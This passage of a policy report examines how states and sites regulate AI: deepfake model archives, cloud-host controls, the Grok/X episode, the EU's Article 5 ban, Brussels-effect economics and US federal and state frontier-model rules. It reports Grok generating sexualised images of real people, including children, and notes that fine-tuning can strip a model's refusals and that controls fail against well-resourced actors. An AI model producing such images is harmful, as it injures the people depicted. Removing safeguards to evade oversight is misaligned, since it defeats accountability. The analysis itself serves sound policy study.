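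Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) report a much higher figure in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. From late January to early March 2026, they collected links to 1,451 sexual models from a board on the forum 4chan where people request and post sexual deepfakes. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, which the researchers chose not to name. About 63 per cent of the models had been deleted from their original site at least once and remained available. The figures of 12 and 63 per cent probably differ because the samples do. People who make these images have the most reason to share an archive link when the original has gone, while the 12 per cent covers everything Wang, Xu and Lin found in an archive, whether or not anyone wanted it.

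Removal still achieves something, partly because archiving depends on a few people and companies. The archive in Wang, Xu and Lin's survey often held only links, many of them to Hugging Face. The 3,820 files they traced there came from just 424 accounts. Most of the folders had no description, so users were unlikely to notice and report them, but Hugging Face could search for the files itself. Wang, Xu and Lin propose that sites share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. This would catch exact copies but not altered ones, because even a slight change gives a file a new fingerprint.

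Removal also makes it harder for casual users to find a model and for its maker to profit from it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual deepfakes, describes an app that stopped rewarding users for promoting it. Promotional mentions of the app on Reddit fell sharply, although some users moved to other apps. The study also found that people turned to file-sharing services when Civitai removed models of real people.

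Deleting models of particular faces does little to protect people who are not famous. Cui and colleagues classed 56 per cent of the sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board as showing people who were not celebrities. An adapter that reproduces a celebrity's face has to be trained on a set of photographs, but newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single picture. Most of the videos were made with Wan, a general-purpose open-weight video model that no site would remove under a rule against models of particular people.

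Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. EU hosting law, by contrast, mainly requires sites to act after a complaint. Quick removal may prevent most of the harm from a photograph, but by the time a site removes a model, someone may already have a copy they can use to cause harm.

### Civitai leaves the UK

Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025. It said a company of its size could not bear the cost and legal risk of complying with the Online Safety Act. The Act succeeded in that a site that would not meet British requirements stopped serving British users, but it did not change what Civitai offered anyone else. British users could also get round the block by disguising their location, or find many of the same models on another site. Wang, Xu and Lin found that about 41 per cent of the models in their survey were copies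 that one site had taken from another.

Civitai's ban on models of real people, two months earlier, went further because it applied worldwide. The company was under pressure, partly from companies it relied on to take payments. A site can do without British visitors more easily than without card payments. But this is only one case, and new regulations also contributed to the ban, so it does not show that payment companies will generally succeed where regulators fail.

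### Controls where models run

Cloud companies have more control than distribution sites because the model never leaves their machines. Ansari examined twenty controls that these companies could use. Some monitor use, for example by counting each customer's requests and tracing them to an account. Some restrict it, through filters, rate limits, regional limits or the suspension of a customer. Others provide evidence, such as a signed record of an AI agent's actions. Ansari found the underlying technology for fifteen of the twenty already in commercial use at companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These findings rest on one author's ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The ratings also show only that the technology exists, and a regulator might need much stronger assurance that a host was using it honestly.

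A single state could probably require most of these fifteen controls from any cloud company that sells there. Chile, for example, could make such companies verify their business customers, keep records of use for a set period and suspend a customer on a regulator's order. A rule that required filtering would have to specify who must switch the filter on, because the companies' products differ. OpenAI offers a filter as a separate free service that the customer's software must call, Amazon sells one that customers configure, and Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers.

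Some orders would require more than a company offers. In May 2026, Anthropic's own service let customers keep processing in the United States or leave the location open, so a hospital that had to keep processing in Chile would have needed another supplier. No state can yet rely on cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, because the technique needs years more research. Ansari also notes that no country alone can build certification bodies whose findings several governments accept.

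These controls work best against customers with few resources. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against such users, but only three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A separate filter or rate limit on the host's machines can still work after fine-tuning, but only while the model stays there. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, there is no host to keep records or receive an order.

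Requirements are also hard to enforce against hosts that do not sell in the country. The cloud company in Singapore from the earlier example may have no customers or other business in Chile, so Chile would have few ways to penalise it.

Ansari nevertheless argues that much of the world has real leverage only at the point of use, since few countries contain the data centres where companies train leading models. This is persuasive for ordinary commercial use, such as the hospital's, but much less so for the people with the most to hide, because they have a strong reason to run their own copy of a model.

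### Grok and X, January 2026

Grok's developer, xAI, bought X in March 2025, so one group of companies controlled both the model and the platform where its pictures appeared. In early January 2026, users found they could reply to a photograph of a clothed person and have Grok post a sexualised version in the same thread. The targets included private citizens and children.

Estimates of the number of sexualised images conflict. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites analyses that put the peak at more than 6,700 an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over eleven days, including 23,000 of children. That averages about 11,400 an hour, well above the reported peak, so the analysts must have counted different things.

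X's leadership at first dismissed the reports as "legacy media lies". Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok altogether. They could do this because Grok ran on the company's own servers. Blocking a website doesn't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. India demanded an audit and threatened to remove X's "safe harbour", its legal immunity for what users post. The threat was severe because losing that immunity would have exposed X to claims over every kind of post, not only Grok's pictures.

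The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Ofcom opened one under the Online Safety Act, where fines can reach 10 per cent of revenue. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists two more investigations, by the data protection authorities of the UK and Ireland.

In January, before any of these investigations could have ended in a fine, X restricted image generation for some users and said it had fixed the problem. The timing suggests that blocks, threats and publicity led the company to act sooner than the formal process would have. The effects of the three are hard to separate because they came within weeks of one another.

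Lau and colleagues report that many experts think the case exposed a gap, because content moderation laws applied to Grok only after the harm had happened. That overstates the gap in the EU, where X already had to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. But this duty concerned the platform's risks in general, and no EU law yet banned an AI system for producing such images.

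### The EU ban of December 2026

EU legislators closed that gap within months. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, added the ban in March 2026 to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, and the Parliament adopted a similar text. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) put the ban into Article 5 of the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 prohibition is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

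The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It applies to systems already in use as well as new ones, and to suppliers outside the EU. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if producing such material is its purpose. A general image generator is also illegal if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system in order to make such material.

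Grok as it worked in early January would almost certainly have met both conditions, since a user needed only to type a request. The Commission would have been responsible for enforcing the ban against it. National authorities enforce the ban against most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms and systems whose maker belongs to the same group as the model's developer.

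It is less clear whether the ban applies to other hosts. Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and its recital discusses only providers and deployers. A site that stores other people's files is normally neither. The ban also covers AI systems, and according to the AI Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. About 95 per cent of the models in Wang, Xu and Lin's survey were adapters, which are even further from being complete systems.

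The Digital Services Act may fill part of this gap, because its broad definition of illegal content includes material connected with an unlawful product. If someone uploads a complete "nudifying" program in breach of the ban and the site receives a complaint, it would probably have to remove the program or risk liability. The argument for requiring removal is weaker if the upload is only an adapter. A company that runs such models for customers faces more legal risk, because it supplies a working service and may count as a provider. Wang, Xu and Lin matched 3,930 of the models they studied to entries in the catalogues of two such companies, with nearly all the matches in one catalogue.

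Whether developers of open-weight models can comply depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. According to the recital, the steps a developer can take after misuse depend on how it released the system, including as open source, but developers are still expected to have adequate safeguards at release, which may include cleaning the training data. A user can download an adapter and load it into an open image model in minutes. If courts treat that as a minor change, developers of many open image generators will struggle to show that their safeguards are adequate. If courts treat it as significant, those developers can comply even while people keep using their models with adapters to make the images the ban is meant to prevent.

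## When a developer complies, makes a separate version or leaves the market

When a foreign government imposes a new safety duty, a developer can change its product worldwide or only in that government's market. It can also withdraw the product or delay its release there, much as the hosting site Civitai did when it blocked British visitors. Or it can break the rule and risk the penalty. American developers may also get political help from Washington. The developer's choice affects people outside the regulator's market. A patient in Chile gets a safer model if the developer changes it everywhere to satisfy the European Union, but not if it makes a separate European version.

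### The conditions for a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* separates a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in other markets, from a de jure effect, in which the rules shape other countries' laws. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect. The regulating state must have a large market and the capacity to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and they must govern something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than investment. Finally, the company must find it impractical or too expensive to make a different product for each market. When all five conditions hold, the company does best by making all its products to the strictest standard.

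Forecasts of the AI Act's influence abroad have differed. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought a de facto effect was particularly likely at large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, so nobody can test that forecast yet. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* predicted limited influence. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the Act's effect abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May called the evidence mixed in *The EU AI Act*.

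The EU meets the market-size condition for American developers but not for Chinese ones. According to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by a Washington think tank, American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of Europe's chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03 per cent. Among German companies that use AI, more than 76 per cent rely on American models, 2 per cent on China's DeepSeek and 1 per cent on Qwen, another Chinese model. American developers therefore have many European customers to lose. But these figures do not show how much of a developer's revenue comes from Europe, which matters more to its decision.

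The EU has strong legal powers to enforce its rules but less capacity to use them. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results. The Office has few safety staff, however, and Iradukunda (2025), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, warns that a lack of resources may lead it to let developers take the lead in implementing the Code of Practice.

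Whether EU rules are stricter depends partly on what developers would do anyway. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading developers' existing voluntary commitments and practices. Where the two match, complying takes little extra effort, and the Code mainly discourages developers from dropping the practice later. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code will probably also push frontier developers towards safer practices. The EU's rules may not remain the strictest. Slaughter and May points out that testing by outsiders before release, which several industry leaders have called for, could have more force than the AI Act, since the Act mostly leaves testing to developers.

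The AI Act clearly meets the condition about things that cannot move away, because European users stay in Europe even if a developer moves its headquarters. Leaving the market may not end a company's exposure either. Slaughter and May notes that the Act also covers providers outside the EU if their AI systems' output is used there, so an image made in India and shared on European social media could bring its provider within the law. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not have this result on its own, but they do not make clear how a provider could prove that a use was unauthorised. Other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough.

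### Can a developer comply in one market only?

The last condition is the most disputed. Christoph, in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026), argues that companies can confine AI compliance to Europe, which they could not do with data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led companies to rebuild their systems for storing data, processing it and recording consent. After that, they had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers the minimum. This adds little cost because the developer has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, because rules on reducing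 their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves. The EU could then influence developers worldwide if it specified the changes early enough.

*Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2025) argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the whole model, rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the minimum standard worldwide for developers that sign it.

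Christoph and Iradukunda agree that a developer would find it expensive to maintain several versions of a model, but they disagree about how many of the EU's duties affect the model itself. Some duties are easier to limit to Europe than others. A developer can report incidents only to the AI Office. It can also filter European customers' requests differently, as cloud companies already can. Security is much harder to limit to Europe, because a thief who copies a model from a server in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. The developer must therefore protect every copy. Evaluation falls in between, because testing the model once reveals its dangers everywhere. The developer could ignore the results outside Europe, but a court elsewhere might hold the written record of a danger it left in place against it.

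The cost of making a separate version that behaves differently depends on how the developer changes the model. Wang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning modifies an existing model without rebuilding it, so a developer could make a European version without repeating the original training. Running the second version may cost more than making it. Slaughter and May says that serving a different model in each region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power, and the developer would also have to test each version. If a rule required the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, a separate version would need a new training run and cost far more. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strongest for security and training data, and Christoph's for reporting and disclosure.

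The clearest recent case of worldwide compliance is Anthropic's text watermark. Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic announced it would do this for new models wherever it offers Claude, its AI model. A language model often has several suitable candidates for the next word and uses a random number to choose among them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether a long enough passage fits the pattern. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic also adds digital signatures to media files.

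Anthropic said it was applying the watermark globally because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Slaughter and May suspects that the cost of serving different models in different regions influenced the decision more than European law did. But the watermark works by changing how Claude picks words, which does not seem to require a separately trained model. Another possible reason is that text crosses borders easily. Someone in Toronto may use Claude to write to a reader in Paris, and the Act's rule on output used in the EU could then apply.

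This case supports Iradukunda only to a limited extent. The watermark is a labelling measure, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a costly safety requirement. Anthropic is also still considering other approaches and might later confine the watermark to Europe. Many users objected online that the watermark could affect Claude's wording, which gives Anthropic some reason to do so.

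### What each choice costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer might compare its options. Suppose it has an annual turnover of €60 billion, earns 20 per cent of this in the EU and makes a 30 per cent profit on its sales. Its European revenue is then €12 billion a year and its European profit €3.6 billion, which it would lose by leaving for a year. It considers three possible EU requirements:

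| Requirement | Comply worldwide | Comply only in the EU | Leave the EU for a year | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra paperwork | More than €50 million | €50 million | €3.6 billion | Comply only in the EU |
| A change to the model | €400 million | €700 million | €3.6 billion | Comply worldwide |
| A redesign that delays the next model | €5 billion | Impossible | €3.6 billion | Leave |

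The developer does the paperwork only for Europe because it gains nothing by doing it elsewhere. It changes the model for everyone because a separate European version would cost the same €400 million to make, plus €300 million to test and run. It would make the separate version if customers outside Europe disliked the change so much that it lost more than €300 million in profit, or €1 billion in sales at its 30 per cent margin. It gives up its European profit for a year rather than do the redesign, because delaying its next model in every country would lose it more.

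The case for leaving is weaker than the table suggests. The delay happens once, but the developer loses its European profit every year it stays away. After two years it would have lost €7.2 billion, more than the delay would have cost. The yearly loss would also be more than €3.6 billion, because the developer would still have to train its models for everyone else. The €3.6 billion figure counts all €8.4 billion of the costs assigned to European customers as savings. If half of those costs were for training and research, leaving would cost €7.8 billion in the first year alone, and the developer would do better to accept the delay.

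The developer could also ignore the rule. Suppose it expects a 20 per cent chance of the maximum fine, which for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover, or €1.8 billion. The expected fine is €360 million, slightly less than the €400 million cost of changing the model, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule if the fine were the only penalty. But the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. If there is the same 20 per cent chance of losing a year's European profit, the expected loss rises by €720 million to €1.08 billion, and complying is cheaper. Including the lost profit lowers the chance of punishment above which complying is cheaper from about 22 per cent to just over 7 per cent.

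A developer that breaks the rule may not save the €400 million either, because it would still have to change the model if it wanted to stay in Europe. But the Commission might fine it less than the maximum, or hesitate to order it to withdraw a model. Europe's reliance on American models gives developers more to lose, but it also means a withdrawal would hurt the many European companies that depend on the model. A developer might reasonably think such an order much less likely than a fine.

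For a company with many other businesses, the possible fine may be large compared with its AI revenue. Nagrath cites Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. At the 3 per cent cap, Microsoft's maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue. Nagrath regards this as an unfair burden on American companies. A regulator could reply that a fine based only on AI revenue would hardly deter a company of that size. But the large fine might also lead a company with modest AI sales in Europe to withhold its AI products there and continue to sell everything else.

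A small country has much less influence. If Chile accounted for 0.3 per cent of the invented developer's turnover, the developer would earn €54 million a year there and would leave rather than spend €400 million on a change that only Chile required. Chile would do better to require something that the developer already does for the EU, because complying would cost the developer almost nothing extra.

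### Products delayed, withheld or reduced in Europe

Developers have held back AI products from the EU fairly often, though mostly not because of AI safety rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, studied 375 releases of large language models between June 2018 and May 2026. According to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, GovAI found that at least 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States, or never, compared with 7 per cent for the UK. Meta held back the most, with 26 per cent of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Some delays were fairly short, such as the 71-day wait in the EU for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app.

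GovAI identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, a total that seems to combine the EU and the UK. Data protection law was the largest regulatory obstacle and affected images, audio and live video more than text. The study ended before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it cannot show how developers will respond to them.

The EU and the UK differ even though their data protection laws are similar. The researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to training and releasing language models. If they are right, a regulator could prevent some delays by giving guidance earlier, without weakening the rule.

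Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe and then released a separate, reduced version there, while users elsewhere kept the full one. In 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta paused the assistant's European launch. A month after the request, Meta said it would also withhold its new Llama models that handle images as well as text, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week* reports that Meta later launched the assistant in 41 European countries, but at first mainly for text. Meta said it hoped eventually to offer Europeans the same features as Americans.

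In June 2026, Apple said it could not launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones or iPads in the EU, though it still planned to offer it there on Mac computers, watches and Vision Pro headsets. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, which it said would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple had proposed a version for the EU and that, by Apple's account, the Commission accepted none of its suggestions.

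The Commission rejected Apple's account. According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, a spokesperson said that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The two accounts are compatible, because Apple wanted the 18 months to build an intermediary system through which rival assistants could work safely. It had a European version in mind, but not one that would comply at launch. Apple benefits from blaming a law it wants changed for a missing product, and the Commission has an interest in denying that its rules keep products out. Apple gave no date for a European launch on iPhones.

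Europe provides nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales, but Apple could hold back Siri AI and still sell iPhones to Europeans. It risked only the sales that depended on the new assistant, which limited the Commission's influence over the company. A developer whose main product is an AI model would lose most of its European business if it withheld that model.

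## Why the United States objects, and what it requires at home

American companies that dislike a foreign rule can ask their government for help, and since January 2025 the government has been willing to give it. President Trump's officials argue that foreign AI rules fall mainly on American companies, slow the United States in its competition with China, let foreign officials govern companies that answer to American voters, and restrict free speech. At home, several states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the federal government has begun asking for access to new models before release.

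### Which foreign rules cause the anger

Most of the American anger is about laws that have little to do with AI safety. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act and data protection law. American officials also object to the Digital Markets Act, which Apple blamed for the absence of Siri AI, and to several countries' taxes on the local revenue of large online companies.

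Those complaints do not automatically apply to safety duties. A digital tax moves money from an American company to a foreign treasury, and the Digital Markets Act makes large companies open their products to competitors. A duty to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does neither, and Americans benefit too if the developer then fixes the model.

American officials also criticise AI safety rules directly. Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that too many international bodies have advocated burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a fuller argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that a focus on "safety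 and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he said the world had left unrealised for decades. A rule can avoid protecting established companies by exempting small ones, as most of the American laws and bills described below do.

### The cost to American companies

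Nagrath makes the economic case with figures in a September 2026 think tank article on the AI Act. American developers produced 40 foundation models in 2024 and European developers produced 3. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 7 are American and 1 is European. American companies make up 65 per cent of an industry report's list of 20 leading companies in European healthcare AI. American companies, which have the most models and customers in Europe, will therefore do most of the work of complying.

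The figures are mostly correct, but they support a narrower conclusion than Nagrath's. If 7 of the 12 developers are American and 1 is European, the other 4 come from elsewhere, so the strictest duties do not fall on Americans alone. The 7 per cent maximum fine that Nagrath cites is for prohibited practices, not for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The healthcare companies would mostly come under the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. Nagrath's argument also rests on market shares and maximum fines, which do not show how much a company would spend to comply.

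A rule can fall mostly on foreigners without discriminating against them, as a food safety law does in a country that imports most of its food. The AI Act gives France's Mistral the same duties as an American developer with a similar model. Chinese developers have the same duties, and any with few European customers pay more per customer, because documenting and testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. The American complaint is more convincing about enforcement, because large American companies have assets in Europe, and a Chinese developer with none there could more easily ignore a fine.

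### Competition with China

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States had to win the AI race with China and that he would not "stifle growth", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Nagrath argues that large fines would leave American companies with less to invest and less willing to try new things. Chinese companies, with less to lose in Europe, could meanwhile spend more on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

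This is hard to accept for the EU's present rules, given the sums involved. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, an average of about $175 billion each. Lawfare estimates Alphabet's maximum fine at just over €9 billion, about 6 per cent of that average. Alphabet would pay that much only if it broke the law and received the heaviest penalty.

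Delay could matter more than money. If a developer had to wait three months for a foreign government's approval, a Chinese competitor could catch up in that time. The AI Act requires no approval and sets no waiting period, but the risk of delay would be greater if twenty governments each demanded their own tests. They could avoid much of that delay by accepting one another's results.

How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead, which the objectors disagree about. Nagrath says the gap is narrowing. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump said "we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A country with a large lead has time for some testing. Rules may also help American companies sell their products. Kratsios named lack of trust as one of two main limits on the use of AI in the United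 States, and said policy frameworks protecting the public were needed to earn that trust.

### Who should govern American companies

The sovereignty argument applies whatever a rule costs. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and that other governments should do the same for their own people. American voters did not choose the European Commission and cannot remove it, yet its officials can demand documents from a company in California and set a fine that takes account of the company's sales in Ohio.

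Under Kratsios's principle, Europeans may also make rules for models sold in Europe. His speech was mainly against a global regulator. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he warned against letting international dialogue "drift towards global governance" and encouraged regulation country by country. That same month, more than 20 leaders endorsed a call for mandatory independent testing before release and for work on an international institution to set standards. The United States can reject that institution without denying that a state may regulate its own market. In New Delhi, Kratsios advised other countries against regulating heavily, but he also said that AI governance "must be local". The United States has also signed an international text, the New Delhi summit's declaration, after declining to sign the one in Paris (Brookings, 2026).

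The objection is stronger when a foreign rule changes what Americans get. Americans received Anthropic's text watermark, a response to EU law, without their representatives voting on it. But American decisions affect foreigners in the same way. By Kratsios's own figures, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. They cannot vote in American elections, yet American rules, or the lack of rules, help determine which models reach them. Sovereignty therefore gives a government a good claim to control what companies sell in its territory and a much weaker claim to control what they do elsewhere.

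American voters do not seem to share the administration's dislike of AI rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. They may still prefer that their own government, rather than a foreign one, write the rules.

### Free speech

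Vance also said in Paris that American AI must not become a tool of censorship. American constitutional law protects more speech than European law does, and language models produce text, so a rule about a model's answers can become a rule about speech. Some of the systemic risks in EU rules, such as harmful manipulation, are broadly worded, and a cautious developer might train its model to avoid lawful political opinions. If it sold the same model everywhere, the model would avoid those opinions for American users too.

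This is a good reason to define manipulation narrowly, but a weak objection to most safety duties. A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons, protect it from thieves and report accidents without making it favour or avoid any opinion. The American government also tries to influence what models say. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists an earlier Trump order, from July 2025, against "woke AI", which sets conditions for models that federal agencies buy. This is milder than a legal duty, because a customer may choose what to buy. But a developer that sells one model to everybody might change it for everybody to keep the government's business, and American officials fear the same effect from European law.

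### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American safety law for frontier developers. Its full requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as South Korea's. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

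California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what the EU could fine the largest developers. California does not require an outside audit, and SB 53 does not let officials inspect a model or stop its release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

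The federal government has tried to weaken state laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts. Congress had been unwilling to help. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

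This campaign is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's view that AI governance must be local. The administration could argue that the country needs a single standard because models cross state lines, but the same reasoning would support the international rules it rejects, since models cross national borders just as easily.

### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. It tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. CAISI has no permanent basis in law,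 so a president could close it.

The government went further on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The order followed Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains the procedure. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark, and the National Security Agency sets the score above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before wider release. "Trusted partners", which the government helps to choose, then get early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

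Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and another would have made the review mandatory. The trigger is a model's measured ability, which avoids the weakness of thresholds based on training computation. But the benchmark is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is good. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not reveal the review framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

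A company may also find it hard to refuse to participate. Taft expects that participation may become an industry norm. The government is a large customer, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could let it punish companies in conflict with the administration. The EU's compulsory procedure protects companies better in this respect because it includes a hearing and court review.

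### The proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft law on AI. It would have made large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In July they put the safety rules into a separate bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), known as the FRONTIER Act.

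The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. If its revenue over three years exceeds $50 million and it has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, it would also have to publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit. The six-monthly assessments would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. They would cover models that a developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

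A violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million. Ignoring exchange rates, that is more than the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover for any developer with a turnover below about $12 billion. The bill could therefore be harsher than the Act on medium-sized developers and milder on the largest ones.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an incident killing more than 50 people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would bar the president and every federal agency from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way, which would protect developers from improvised orders.

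In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The June draft's ban on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the July bill's ban has no end date. The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of fifty (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Critics say that a weak federal law would then prevent states from passing stronger ones. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the June draft within hours.

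Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a different approach, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. As of September the negotiators had not published a text or settled who would test the models.

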